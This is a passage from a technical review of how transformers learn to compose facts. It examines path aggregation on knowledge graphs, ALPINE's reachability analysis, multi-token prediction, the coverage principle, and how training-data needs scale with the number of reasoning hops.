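To give the divergences a scale, Wang and colleagues also measured how far each language model's predictions were from two reference distributions, one spreading probability equally over the correct answers and the other over all entities. The language models were closer to the all-entity distribution on Countries and to the correct-answer distribution on UMLS. The paper concludes that the models' predictions were more evenly spread on UMLS because many rules there are similarly useful.

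The comparison seems to support the opposite conclusion. For a question with one correct answer among 227 entities, a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly has a divergence of 0.11 from the correct-answer distribution and 2.3 from the uniform one. A much flatter model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 has divergences of 2.3 and 0.09. The pattern on Countries therefore looks more like that of the flat model, although a few confident mistakes could also produce it. Questions with several correct answers complicate the comparison, because a model can be close to the correct-answer distribution without favouring any one answer. These reference values do little to explain why the models behave differently on the two graphs.

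### The effect of walk length

Wang and colleagues also trained models on all five graphs with maximum walk lengths of 1, 5, 7, 10, 15 and 20. Accuracy generally rose a lot between lengths 1 and 5. On most graphs, it fell slightly after its peak. On Countries, for example, it was slightly lower at length 20 than at length 10.

With walks of length 1, the training text is a series of unconnected triples. The large gain from longer walks is the paper's best evidence that the arrangement of facts in the text matters. The formula alone can't explain this gain, because its scores don't depend on that arrangement.

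The gain may not come entirely from seeing paths. The paper doesn't give the number of walks or the total amount of training text for each length. If the number of walks was the same, models trained on longer walks also saw more triples. Walk length can also change how often each triple appears, since a long walk keeps returning to entities that many edges lead to. One way to check would be to shuffle the triples from five-step walks across paragraphs. The new corpus would contain each triple as often as before, but few intact paths. If accuracy fell to the level of models trained on single triples, the gain would be due to the paths.

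The curves for the three larger graphs skip lengths 2 to 4, so they don't show where the gain begins. If the models mostly needed to see two-step paths, much of the improvement should already appear at length 2.

Wang and colleagues attribute the small decline with longer walks to the unrelated triples those walks contain and to a loss of locality. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue in *Why Think Step by Step?* that language models learn to reason from data in which things that depend on each other appear close together, and a very long walk weakens that pattern.

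Both explanations are plausible, but a longer walk still contains the shorter paths. A twenty-step walk includes eighteen overlapping three-step stretches, each intact and in order. Because every chunk has the same length, a chunk made of short walks also contains plenty of unrelated triples, in different paragraphs. Unless the training setup prevented the model from looking across paragraphs, which the paper doesn't mention, the main difference is that short walks have more separators marking where one chain of connected facts ends. This may be why the decline is so much smaller than the initial gain.

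The decline may also be partly due to chance. Wang and colleagues don't mention repeating the training with different random starting weights, and they report the accuracies only as curves. A fall of a point or two on one graph could easily come from variation between runs, though a similar pattern on several graphs makes this less likely.

Language models can also benefit from walks on the larger graphs, but these results don't show whether their answers resemble a path sum. There is reason to expect a poorer match. As a comparison for MINERVA, *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* trained a neural network to predict answers from 100 random paths of up to three steps, all starting at the head entity. This network did worse than MINERVA on all three datasets, either because the random walks missed important paths or because the network failed to pick out the useful paths from the many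 irrelevant ones.

A language model's training text is also only a sample of the possible paths, and it covers a smaller share of them as the graph grows. If every node had ten outgoing edges, a three-step walk from a random entity would have about a 1 in 227,000 chance of following a particular path in Countries, and about 1 in 75 million in NELL-995. The formula calculates the probability of every path exactly, but many paths in NELL-995 may never appear in a language model's training text.

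### Why similar answers don't reveal the method

Wang and colleagues' description of the language models as "very close to a weighted aggregation" is a claim about the models' answers. A model can give exactly the same scores as a path sum without following any paths when it answers a question.

For example, suppose a model represents each country as a vector (a list of numbers), and training has made France's vector the average of its neighbours' vectors:

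$$v_{\text{France}}=\tfrac13\left(v_{\text{Belgium}}+v_{\text{Germany}}+v_{\text{Spain}}\right)$$

To score Western Europe, the model multiplies a country's vector by another vector, u, chosen so that the result is 1 for Belgium and Germany and 0 for Spain. For France, it gets

$$u\cdot v_{\text{France}}=\tfrac13(1+1+0)=\tfrac23$$

This is exactly the path score under the 2011 step probability, but the model never visits Belgium, Germany or Spain when it answers. It has no list of rules and makes a single calculation with a vector it already had. The answer to this question alone is not enough to distinguish this model from one that walks through the graph.

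Earlier research also found that training on paths can help systems that don't aggregate paths. *Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space* (2015) studied models that represent entities as vectors and relations as operations on them. One such model, TransE, adds a vector for each relation to the head entity's vector and looks for the entity nearest to the result. Models trained only on single edges did poorly on questions about longer paths, even when they had seen every edge on the path. Training on whole paths gave the best results. The questions named every relation on the path, so the task was easier in one respect than completing a missing triple. Still, we would expect several kinds of model, not only those that aggregate paths, to improve when trained on walks instead of single triples.

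The interpretation of the results on the two graphs also makes the hypothesis hard to test. On Countries, the language models are about as accurate as the weighted sum, which counts as support. On UMLS, they are more accurate, which Wang and colleagues attribute to better weights for the same kind of sum. But the models could instead be doing something other than a weighted sum, and the accuracy figures don't show which explanation is right.

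Wang and colleagues present path aggregation as only one of many valid explanations, and they list the small scale of their experiments as a limitation. In *Theories of Pre-Trained Language Models with Practical Implications*, a set of slides for a doctoral proposal, Wang sets a stricter standard, that a theory of language models must reveal the mechanism by which they learn or make predictions. (The slides are dated 2023 but discuss the 2024 paper.) Wang leaves how a model's parameters correspond to the theory for future research.

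Changing the graph would be a more direct test than comparing averages. Researchers could remove one of the two paths from France to Western Europe, retrain the model, and see whether its score for that answer falls by as much as the formula predicts. But the model with averaged vectors might also pass this test, since retraining would change its vectors. To find out whether a model follows a path when it answers, researchers would have to look for the bridge entity in its internal activity and see whether altering that activity changes the answer.

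## What training on paths teaches about which nodes can be reached

The path-aggregation formula counts every path in the graph that follows one of its rules, including paths that no training text contained in full. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, also trained small transformers on paths through a graph, but reached a negative result. Their models learned that one node leads to another when both had appeared on a single training path. When the evidence lay in two separate paths, the models mostly missed the connection. (Siwei Wang and the rest of the ALPINE team are not the Wang and colleagues who tested path aggregation.)

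The graph in this work is simpler than a knowledge graph. Its edges have a direction but no relation labels, and each node is one token. A training sequence gives a source, a target and a path from one to the other, so the path from a through b to c becomes "a c a b c", followed by an end-of-line token. In a test, the model receives a source and a target that were never paired in training and must write a path between them. Any valid path counts as correct.

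The reasoning is only partly implicit, because the model writes down each node it visits. But it chooses each next node in a single forward pass, and even the first choice is hard if only some of the source's neighbours lead to the target.

### Two tables that solve the task

An ideal algorithm for the task needs two tables. The adjacency table A has A(i, k) = 1 if there is an edge from node i to node k, and 0 otherwise. The reachability table R has R(j, k) = 1 if some path leads from k to j, and 0 otherwise. At current node i with target j, the algorithm moves to a random node k for which both A(i, k) and R(j, k) are 1, and repeats this until it reaches j. If both tables are correct, it never enters a dead end.

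A transformer with one layer and one attention head can hold both tables. *ALPINE* proves (Theorem 2) that for any graph and any ε > 0, some transformer of this kind writes a valid path for every valid source and target with probability at least 1 − ε. In the construction, all attention goes to the target token and retrieves its row of R. The feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, retrieves the current node's row of A. The network multiplies both rows by a large constant c and adds them. A node with a 1 in both rows gets a score of about 2c and every other node gets at most c + 1, so the softmax gives nearly all the probability to the valid next nodes. The embedding, the vector that represents each token, needs about as many dimensions as the graph has nodes.

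This theorem is only about what the weights can represent. As with the two versions of the one-layer transformer in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, training may never find a solution that the network can represent.

### How training fills the tables

Theorem 3 describes what happens when gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, trains a simplified version of this network. All attention stays fixed on the target. The feed-forward layer is a single matrix, W^M, and the attention layer contributes a second matrix, W^V. There is no layer normalisation and no information about position, and every node has its own coordinate in the embedding. The score of k as the next node, with current node i and target j, is then just the sum of two weights, and the softmax gives

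$$p(k\mid i,j)=\frac{\exp\left(W^M_{ik}+W^V_{jk}\right)}{\sum_{\ell}\exp\left(W^M_{i\ell}+W^V_{j\ell}\right)}$$

W^M can serve as the adjacency table and W^V as the reachability table. Let N_ijk be the number of times in the training data that k comes next when the current node is i and the target is j, and let N_ij be the total over all k. Adding up the negative log-probabilities gives the loss:

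$$L=-\sum_{i,j,k}N_{ijk}\left(W^M_{ik}+W^V_{jk}\right)+\sum_{i,j}N_{ij}\log\sum_{\ell}\exp\left(W^M_{i\ell}+W^V_{j\ell}\right)$$

Its derivative with respect to one entry of W^V is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W^V_{jk}}=\sum_i N_{ij}\,p(k\mid i,j)-\sum_i N_{ijk}$$

The first sum is the number of times the model expects k as the next node on the way to j, and the second is the number of times k actually came next. Gradient descent lowers the weight when the difference is positive and raises it when the difference is negative. There are three cases:

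- If j never appears as a target, both sums are zero and the weight stays where it started.
- If j appears as a target but k never comes next on the way to it, the second sum is zero. The first is positive, because a softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so the weight falls at every step.
- If k does come next on the way to j, the derivative turns negative once the weight is low enough, so the weight can't fall indefinitely.

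The same derivation applies to W^M with i and j exchanged, and there the third case covers exactly the edges that appear in the training paths.

W^V therefore comes to reflect observed reachability, a table with a 1 for target j and node k only if k appears after the source in some training path to j. The source doesn't count because the model never has to predict it as a next node. Two paths that share a node add nothing to the table beyond what each adds alone.

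ALPINE also explains the result through the loss alone. For current node i and target j, the loss is lowest when the model's probability for each next node k equals its training frequency, N_ijk / N_ij. If k leads to j but never followed i on a training path to j, giving k any probability there raises the loss. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the training frequencies are optimal for a model whose scores can be any function of the target and the current node, so this part of the argument doesn't require the scores to be the sum of two tables.

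The more general theorem also weakens the negative result. If the training data never combined current node i with target j, the loss is the same whatever distribution over next nodes the network predicts for that pair. As with France's missing region, what it predicts then depends on which weights the pair shares with other cases. In the simplified network, W^V_jk is the only weight that connects target j with next node k, and training on other paths to j lowers it. The failure to join paths therefore comes from both the loss and this way of sharing weights, and a network that shares them differently could avoid it.

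### A path in two pieces

Suppose a model is trained on the paths a–b–c and c–d–e and the edge a–x, then asked for a path from a to e. The only such path is a–b–c–d–e, so the model has to output b rather than x after a.

The only training path with target e is c–d–e, so the observed reachability table lists just d and e as nodes that lead to e. It omits b and also c, the source of that path. Neither neighbour of a has an entry for e, so the ideal algorithm finds no next node when limited to the observed tables.

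The simplified network still has to output something. If all weights start at zero, each of the six nodes has probability 1/6. Two training predictions have target e (the one from c and the one from d), so the model expects each node 2/6 times on the way to e. The actual count is 1 for d, 1 for e and 0 for the others. One step of gradient descent with step size η therefore raises the W^V weights of d and e by 2η/3 and lowers the other four by η/3. Two predictions also start from a, one leading to b and one to x, so the W^M weights for a change by the same amounts in favour of b and x. In multiples of η, the scores for the first move from a towards e are:

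| Next node | From W^M (current node a) | From W^V (target e) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | +2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| x | +2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| d | −1/3 | +2/3 | 1/3 |
| e | −1/3 | +2/3 | 1/3 |
| a or c | −1/3 | −1/3 | −2/3 |

The correct node ties with a dead end and with two nodes to which node a has no edge. Further training can break the tie, but the W^V weights of b and x for target e stay exactly equal because neither node ever appears on the way to e. Any preference for b over x must come from W^M, which does not depend on the target.

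A training path a–b–c–d–e would solve the problem, as would any other path to e that passes through b. A path that starts at b would not, because b would then be its source.

By the same argument, training on the edge from a to b does not teach the model the edge from b to a. It raises W^M_ab, but W^M_ba is a separate weight, and it falls whenever b is the current node and a node other than a comes next. A language model can learn that Tom is the parent of John without learning that John is the child of Tom, and Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trace this well-known weakness to the same asymmetry in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*. For a simplified model, they prove that the loss on one reversed pair stays high while the training loss becomes very small, even though the training data include both directions of every other pair.

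### What trained models learned

ALPINE then trained ordinary transformers, in which attention was free to change, on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. The models had one to six layers, one to six attention heads and an embedding size of 120. Accuracy fell as the graphs grew. Extra heads made almost no difference and extra layers helped slightly at most, so ALPINE considers embedding size the main constraint.

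To test the prediction about joining paths, they sorted the test pairs by degree. A pair has degree 0 if the observed table lists the source as leading to the target, and degree 1 if it lists one of the source's neighbours instead. It has degree 2 if one of the source's neighbours forms a degree-1 pair with the target. All other pairs, including a and e in the example, have degree 3 or more. Even with six layers and six heads, accuracy was much lower in most cases for pairs of degree 2 or more, where the table lists none of the source's neighbours as leading to the target.

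In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many random graphs of 100 nodes. They trained on every edge and on 20 paths for each of a random 10% of the connected pairs. A one-layer model got 93% of the degree-0 pairs right, 87% at degree 1, 64% at degree 2 and 31% at degree 3. Its overall accuracy was still 89%, because few pairs have a high degree.

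If the model has no information about which neighbour to choose, 64% seems high, but some of it is probably luck. Several neighbours may lead to the target, and after one lucky move the model may reach a node that the table lists. A program that moved to a random neighbour in such cases would show how often random choices succeed. Easy and hard pairs may also differ in more than degree. A target with few entries in the observed table probably appeared in few training paths, so the model was trained on it less.

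The weights provide more direct evidence. In ALPINE's one-layer models, almost all attention went to the target, especially on the graphs of 100 and 200 nodes, and the weights between current and next nodes closely matched the true edges. On these two sizes of graph, the average reachability weight was high for observed pairs. Pairs that were connected but unobserved had almost the same average as pairs with no path between them, as the theorem suggests.

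*Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (Feng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) later measured the same three groups for three versions of the one-layer transformer and five sizes of graph, and its results only partly agree with the earlier ones. Observed pairs again had the highest weights. But in 13 of the 15 combinations, the weights of connected but unobserved pairs were closer to those of observed pairs than to those of unconnected pairs. The weights therefore contained information about connections that appeared in no training path.

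This doesn't necessarily mean that the models had joined paths. Theorem 3 gives only the direction a weight moves in, not how far. W^V_jk falls fastest when the model often predicts k on the way to j, which tends to happen when k is a neighbour of nodes on training paths to j. If such a neighbour could reach j, it would probably have appeared on one of the sampled paths, and the pair would count as observed. So the weights that fall furthest may mostly belong to neighbours that can't reach j. This would lower the average for unconnected pairs without any inference from one path to another.

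ALPINE also tested models on Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about rearranging coloured blocks one at a time. With four blocks there are 73 arrangements, which serve as nodes, and each legal move is an edge. After training on 80% of all pairs, the models got nearly all the others right. But none of the test pairs had degree 2 or more, so the result doesn't show whether the models can join paths.

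In Blocksworld, every arrangement can reach every other, but 24 of them lead only to themselves in the observed table. These are the 24 ways to stack four blocks in one tower. A tower allows only one move, so a path without repeats can start or end at a tower but never pass through it. In the trained model, the weights for these 24 arrangements were visibly lower than the rest. The model had therefore missed many true connections, but this did not hurt its path-finding, since no sensible path to another arrangement goes through a tower.

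### Predicting two nodes ahead

One possible remedy is to change the loss. In multi-token prediction, a model learns to predict several upcoming tokens at once. Meta and DeepSeek have both used this method, and Zhong and colleagues studied whether it helps transformers join paths. Their model predicts the next two nodes during training but generates one node at a time when tested.

In their simplified version, a transfer matrix W^T converts the scores for the next node into scores for the node after that:

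$$\text{score}_2(k'\mid i,j)=\sum_k\left(W^M_{ik}+W^V_{jk}\right)W^T_{kk'}$$

The model can predict the second node well only if W^T contains the graph's edges, so training makes W^T resemble the adjacency table. Errors in the second prediction also change W^V. If the model gives the second node k′ too little probability, gradient descent raises W^V_jk for every node k that has a positive weight to k′ in W^T, whether or not k has appeared on a path to j.

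For example, take the training paths p–q–r–s and u–v–r–w. Node v leads to s through r, but no training path to s contains v. Training on the second path stores the edge from v to r in W^T. At the start of the first path, the current node is p, the target is s and the node two steps ahead is r. Both q and v have edges to r, so making r more probable raises the weights of both as steps towards s. This correctly connects v to s, a connection the observed table lacks. But W^M is part of the same sum, so the update also raises W^M_pv and creates a false edge from p to v.

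This mechanism passes reachability back by one edge. It doesn't solve the example with a and e, because b is two edges from d, the nearest node with an entry for e. In practice, a learned transfer matrix also represents some longer connections as if they were edges, and Zhong and colleagues think this helps with degree-3 pairs.

They checked the mechanism in a simplified 100-node model whose transfer matrix they fixed to the true adjacency table. The average W^V weight was 0.63 for observed pairs, 0.34 for the unobserved pairs that the mechanism should add, and −0.01 for the rest. The side effect was present but weak, with false edges averaging 0.16 in W^M compared with 1.90 for true edges.

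The gains in accuracy were modest without further changes to the model:

| Training method | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next node only | 92.6% | 86.6% | 63.8% | 30.8% |
| Two nodes, separate outputs | 92.0% | 85.5% | 66.4% | 36.1% |
| Two nodes, with the true next node as extra input | 94.1% | 90.0% | 69.5% | 39.3% |
| The same, with a six-layer transformer as transfer layer | 94.6% | 90.1% | 72.6% | 43.8% |

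The transfer layer receives the extra input during training so that mistakes in predicting the next node don't interfere with learning to predict the one after it. Even the best version in the table fails on more than half of the degree-3 pairs.

Plain two-node training can also lower accuracy. On 300-node graphs with an embedding size of 120, degree-2 accuracy fell from 56% to 50%, though with 320 dimensions it rose by about 2 points. Zhong and colleagues also used a harder version of Blocksworld, in which the training data contained all the single moves but only a limited number of longer paths. With 500 paths of each length, next-node training scored 78%, plain two-node training 76% and the best enhanced version 86%.

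Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found a much larger benefit on a task in which the prompt lists the edges of the graph. The model had to choose between two branches, only one of which led to the target. Accuracy stayed at chance (50%) with next-token training but reached 100% with two-token training. They prove that, in a simplified two-layer model, the second prediction leads to a backward search from the target. Because the graph is in the prompt, the result is about searching a graph and not about combining facts stored in the weights.

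Adding the model's own successes to the training data can also extend the observed table. In their 2025 study of reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues show that rewarding a model with 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise gives the same loss as ordinary training on the valid paths it generates. If the model happens to generate a valid path that joins two fragments, that path becomes training data and its nodes enter the table. Retrying can also help without further training. Feng and colleagues taught a model to output a special token after moving along an edge that doesn't exist, and a program outside the model then restarted the attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.1, twenty attempts give an 88% chance of at least one valid path, although they don't make the reachability table more complete.

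### A table of pairs and a shared rule

Path aggregation and ALPINE seem to disagree about the route from a to e. A sum over paths in the graph gives b a positive score as a step towards e and gives x zero, whereas observed reachability treats b and x alike. Each entry in a reachability table covers only one pair of nodes, but a rule such as "neighbour of, located in" has the same weight for every country. A model could therefore learn the rule from other countries and apply it to France, even if no training walk ever connected France to Western Europe. The two accounts agree more closely if we add the path-aggregation work's assumption that a model can only aggregate paths written out in its training data.

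ALPINE's graphs have no relation labels, so the only rule to learn is the general one that if there is an edge from i to k, and k leads to j, then i leads to j. Applying it repeatedly would fill in the whole reachability table. The simplified network can't apply this rule, because each entry of W^V is a separate number that doesn't depend on the entries for neighbouring nodes.

That independence comes from the theorem's simplifications. With attention fixed on the target and a single linear layer, the network can't look up a neighbour's neighbours before predicting the next node. With one coordinate per node, nodes in similar positions share no weights. The trained one-layer models came close to some of these assumptions. Besides the attention pattern, the ALPINE team found that the feed-forward layer's output could be approximated by a sum of one part for the current node and one for the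 target, with an average cosine similarity between 0.87 and 0.93 (1 means that the vectors point in the same direction). Deeper models can depart from the assumptions in more ways, so their difficulty with high-degree pairs is an experimental finding about these random graphs, not a consequence of the theorem.

On more regular graphs, transformers can infer connections they haven't seen. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained four-layer models on pairs of nodes labelled "yes" or "no" according to whether a path connects them. The models did well on grids with few dimensions, worse on grids with more, and poorly on graphs made up of many separate chains. In these grids, edges run in one direction along each dimension, so a path exists exactly when no coordinate decreases between the start and the goal. A model that learns suitable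 coordinates can therefore compare the positions of two nodes instead of memorizing which pairs are connected.

These models learned from labels, including negative ones, rather than from paths, so they don't contradict Theorem 3. But they show that ALPINE's broader claim that transformers "cannot identify reachability relationships through transitivity" is too strong. Other transformers have found whole paths through graphs after memorising only the individual edges.

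## How many examples it takes to learn a composition

A model's training data may never combine two facts, yet may combine each of them with others. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, worked out when such partial evidence is enough to answer a two-hop question and how much of it a model needs. (They later revised the paper as *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2026).) Like observed reachability, their account depends only on the contents of the training data. But it allows evidence from one training example to apply to another, provided the data show that parts of the two examples are interchangeable.

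### Swapping one fragment for another

"The year Taylor Swift was born" and "the year the Berlin Wall fell" both lead to the bridge entity 1989, so either phrase can replace the other in a question without changing the answer. A model can discover this without ever seeing the number 1989, if the two phrases keep producing the same answers. Suppose the training data contain these answers and no others:

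| The year… | Wimbledon men's champion | Tour de France winner | Nobel laureate in literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift was born | Boris Becker | Greg LeMond | |
| the Berlin Wall fell | Boris Becker | Greg LeMond | Camilo José Cela |
| Germany was reunified | | Greg LeMond | |

The first two phrases agree in two shared contexts. If a learner accepts that as enough evidence, it can swap them in the third column and correctly name Cela as the laureate for the year of Swift's birth. If it accepted a single shared context, it would also swap in the third phrase, because LeMond won the Tour in both 1989 and 1990. It would then wrongly name Cela as the 1990 laureate instead of Octavio Paz.

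The formal definition has a number k for the amount of evidence required. Call part of a question a fragment and the rest its context, and let C(a) be the set of contexts in which the training data contain fragment a. Two fragments a and a′ are functionally k-equivalent if

$$|C(a)\cap C(a')|\ge k\quad\text{and}\quad f(a,c)=f(a',c)\ \text{ for every } c\in C(a)\cap C(a')$$

where f gives the answer. The substitution graph has one node for every possible question, so it is not a knowledge graph. An edge joins two questions if swapping equivalent fragments turns one into the other. The k-coverage of the training data consists of the training questions and all the questions that a chain of edges connects to them. Because of the chains, two fragments need not share any context themselves. "The year the Game Boy came out" could be linked to Swift's birth through the fall of the Berlin Wall alone.

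According to the coverage principle, if a learner generalises only by such swaps, the training data do not constrain its answers outside this set. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but the claim that transformers generalise only in this way needs evidence.

### Fifty tokens and two random tables

Chang and colleagues tested this on questions made of three tokens, with the answer

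$$t=f_2\big(f_1(x_1,x_2),\,x_3\big)$$

Here x₁ and x₂ stand for an entity and a relation, f₁ gives the bridge entity, and x₃ stands for the second relation. Both functions are random tables, so knowing one entry doesn't help predict any other. With 50 tokens, each table has 2,500 entries. The researchers made 70% of the entries in each table available for training, which allows about 61,000 questions. They trained a 96-million-parameter GPT-2 from random weights on a sample of these questions. Each example contained only the three tokens and the answer, so the model never saw an atomic fact and had to discover that there was a bridge entity.

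With 5,000 examples, every in-domain test question (a new combination of table entries used in training) was covered at k = 1, but this minimal coverage did not make the model learn quickly. With 10,000 examples, the researchers sorted the test questions by the largest k at which each was still covered. The model learned questions with high values much sooner, and those with low values lagged even when training ran for up to 50,000 passes through the data.

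By a rough count, one shared context is weak evidence that two fragments lead to the same bridge entity. Each bridge entity has about 35 available fragments. With 5,000 examples, a fragment shares at least one context with about seven of the 34 others that lead to the same bridge. Two fragments with different bridges have a 1 in 50 chance of giving the same answer in a context they share, and there are so many such fragments that about five of them also match. If the learner has 10,000 examples and requires two shared contexts, a fragment has about eight true partners and, on average, fewer than 0.1 false ones.

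On questions that needed a table entry absent from training, accuracy stayed at the chance level of 2% however long training lasted. Chang and colleagues count this as confirmation of the account, but the tables were random, so no method could do much better than guessing. A stricter test would use questions whose answers can be inferred from the data without swapping, for instance by elimination. The 10,000-example experiment contained no in-domain questions outside 1-coverage, so the link between learning speed and k is better evidence for the account.

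The model's internal vectors also fit the account. Vectors for fragments with the same bridge entity formed tight clusters, most clearly at the second token in the lower layers, and the clusters were tighter for questions with more evidence. When the researchers swapped in vectors from a question with a different bridge, the model's answer tended to change to match the new bridge, so the model was using the vectors to answer.

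The clusters did not resemble the model's vectors for the bridge tokens. They did in another experiment, but it differed in two ways. Its training data also stated all 2,500 first-hop facts, and both hops used the same table. A bridge entity can evidently be represented inside a model without appearing among the tokens the model ranks highly at that point. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* found almost no trace of the author's name partway through a question, but the author could have been represented in another form.

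### Growth with the number of entities

How many examples does complete coverage take as the number of tokens, n, grows? Theorem 6.1 in the revised paper gives the answer for a random sample of questions, if each bridge entity has about n fragments. Apart from logarithmic factors, the required number is

$$N\approx n^{\,2.5-0.5/k}$$

The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k increases.

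The proof considers one bridge entity at a time. Draw a graph whose nodes are the n fragments that lead to this entity, and join two of them if the training data contain both in at least k shared contexts. If this graph is connected for every bridge entity, an answer known for one fragment reaches all the others, and coverage is complete. There are n³ possible questions, so each appears in the data with probability p ≈ N/n³. Two fragments share np² contexts on average, and when this number is small, they share at least k with a probability of about (np²)ᵏ/k!. A random graph of this kind becomes connected when a node has about ln n neighbours on average:

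$$n\cdot\frac{(np^2)^k}{k!}\approx\ln n$$

Solving for p and multiplying by n³ gives

$$N\approx n^{\,2.5-0.5/k}\,(k!\,\ln n)^{1/(2k)}$$

In a sample of fixed size, the numbers of times different questions appear are dependent, because more appearances of one question leave fewer for the others. The full proof instead draws the sample size from a Poisson distribution, which makes these counts independent, and bounds the error this introduces. For k = 1, the logarithmic factor is ln n instead of √(ln n), because each of the n² fragments must also appear at least once.

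Chang and colleagues prove that when k is at least 2, slightly smaller samples usually leave some fragment without a partner. This proof assumes that no two bridge entities agree in k or more contexts, but the paper's own random tables violate that assumption when k is small. With 50 tokens, two bridge entities agree in one context on average, and the most similar of the 1,225 pairs will typically agree in five or six.

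If the exponent is 2.25, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the required data by 4.8. Doubling also gives each table four times as many entries and creates eight times as many possible questions. A larger world therefore requires more examples per fact, but a smaller share of the possible questions.

To measure the exponent, the researchers looked for the smallest dataset on which a model reached 99% accuracy on in-domain test questions within 100 passes of reaching 99% on the training data. They used between 50 and 200 tokens. The exponents were 2.13 for a model with 68 million parameters, 2.26 for 96 million and 2.28 for 1.5 billion, so the extra parameters evidently did not reduce the need for data. Mamba, an architecture without attention, also gave an exponent in the predicted range.

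These measurements fit the theorem, but we can't determine from them how many shared contexts the models require. Over this range of n, the logarithmic factors raise the predicted slope to about 2.22 for k = 1 and 2.30 for k = 2. The researchers located each threshold only to within 25%, which could change a slope by about 0.2, more than the difference between the two predictions.

### When one variable acts by two routes

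Some questions use the same piece of information twice, such as "In 1998, who was president of the country that won that year's World Cup?" The year determines the country, France, and also which French president is meant. Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. In their version, x₂ is an input to both the first table and the second.

Path ambiguity greatly reduces the number of possible swaps. France won the World Cup in both 1998 and 2018, so "the World Cup winner of 1998" and "the World Cup winner of 2018" share a bridge entity, but they are not equivalent because they lead to different presidents. "The World Cup host of 1998" is equivalent to the first phrase because it has the same country and year. In the 50-token task, a fragment shares its bridge entity with about 34 others, but on average fewer than one of those also has the same x₂.

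GPT-2 did not fully learn this task under the usual training limit, even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible examples. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was no better, and Mamba showed a similar pattern. After 36,000 passes through the data, GPT-2 reached 96%, but its internal vectors were grouped by the combination of bridge entity and x₂. It represented France in 1998 separately from France in 2018, with no sign of a shared representation of France.

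No learner could have found the common representation from these data, though Chang and colleagues treat the failure to find it as a limitation of transformers. Renaming the bridge entities differently for each value of x₂, and adjusting the second table to match, would leave every training example unchanged. The examples therefore don't show that France in one year is the same country as France in another. Ordinary text does show this, because it uses the country's name.

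Training the model to name the bridge entity before giving the answer helped a great deal on ordinary tasks. For three-hop questions, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76. The data requirements for two, three and five hops then grew at nearly the same rate, because each written step is a one-hop problem. On the ambiguous task, the same training improved accuracy, but not to the perfect score it achieved on two-hop questions, and the vectors still depended partly on x₂.

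Chang and colleagues suggest that the model still lacks evidence that fragments with the same bridge entity lead to the same second step, since this holds only if x₂ is also the same. The size of the second table may also matter, because adding x₂ as an input increases it from 2,500 entries to 125,000. In a set of 50,000 examples, an available entry appears about 29 times in the ordinary task but only about once in the ambiguous one. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from having too few examples of each entry rather than from the two routes themselves.

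These routes through a calculation differ from the paths that path aggregation adds up. The walks from France through Belgium and through Germany are separate evidence for the same answer, Western Europe, and each raises its score. In the World Cup question, the calculation needs both of the year's routes to give a president, so they are not separate evidence. The tables also give each fragment exactly one bridge entity, whereas "neighbour of" leads from France to several. The difficulty with path ambiguity is therefore not evidence against the claim that extra paths in a graph help a model infer a fact.

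### More hops

A model trained on all the atomic facts still needs composed examples. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models from scratch on statements such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The statements covered every fact about every entity. Their larger dataset had 500 entities and 20 relations, and the smaller one had 250 entities and 10 relations. They arranged the entities in five layers. Each relation linked an entity to a random entity in the next layer, and all questions started in the bottom layer. The table shows the smallest number of training questions, among those they tried, that gave more than 80% accuracy on new questions.

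| Dataset | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, number of questions | 4,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Small, share of all possible questions | 80% | 40% | 16% |
| Large, number of questions | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Large, share of all possible questions | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

Accuracy rose abruptly with more training questions. On the large dataset, accuracy on four-hop questions was 6.3% with a million training questions and 100% with two million. Larger GPT-2 models needed the same amounts of training data on the small dataset, as did a pretrained GPT-2 on the large one.

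Yao and colleagues conclude that the required data grow exponentially with the number of hops. Three data points are not enough to establish an exponential law, and the researchers tried no smaller two-hop training sets, so the growth from two hops to three may be even steeper. They identified the main cause as the number of possible relation sequences. When all the four-hop questions used the same first two relations, that number dropped from 160,000 to 400, and 20,000 questions were enough.

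Coverage alone doesn't explain these thresholds. With 100,000 three-hop questions on the large dataset, two first-hop fragments with the same bridge entity share about six contexts, and fragments with different bridge entities would almost never share that many. Shared contexts therefore clearly distinguish interchangeable fragments from the rest, yet the model's accuracy was 4.9%. It needed twice as many questions to reach 94.6%.

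In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove that a practical learner can need more data than it takes to determine the answer. In their task, the prompt lists k ways of reordering N items. The learner must alternate these with k hidden reorderings, which it has to infer from examples. They consider learners that can only ask for averages over the data and receive them with some error, a common simplified model of gradient descent. Such a learner needs either about N^(ck) queries, for some constant c > 0, or an error as small as about 1/N^(ck). Averaging over m examples typically leaves an error of about 1/√m, so either the computation or the number of examples must grow exponentially with k. Intuitively, learning one hidden reordering barely improves the final answer while the others remain unknown, so the learner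 gets almost no signal that it is on the right track.

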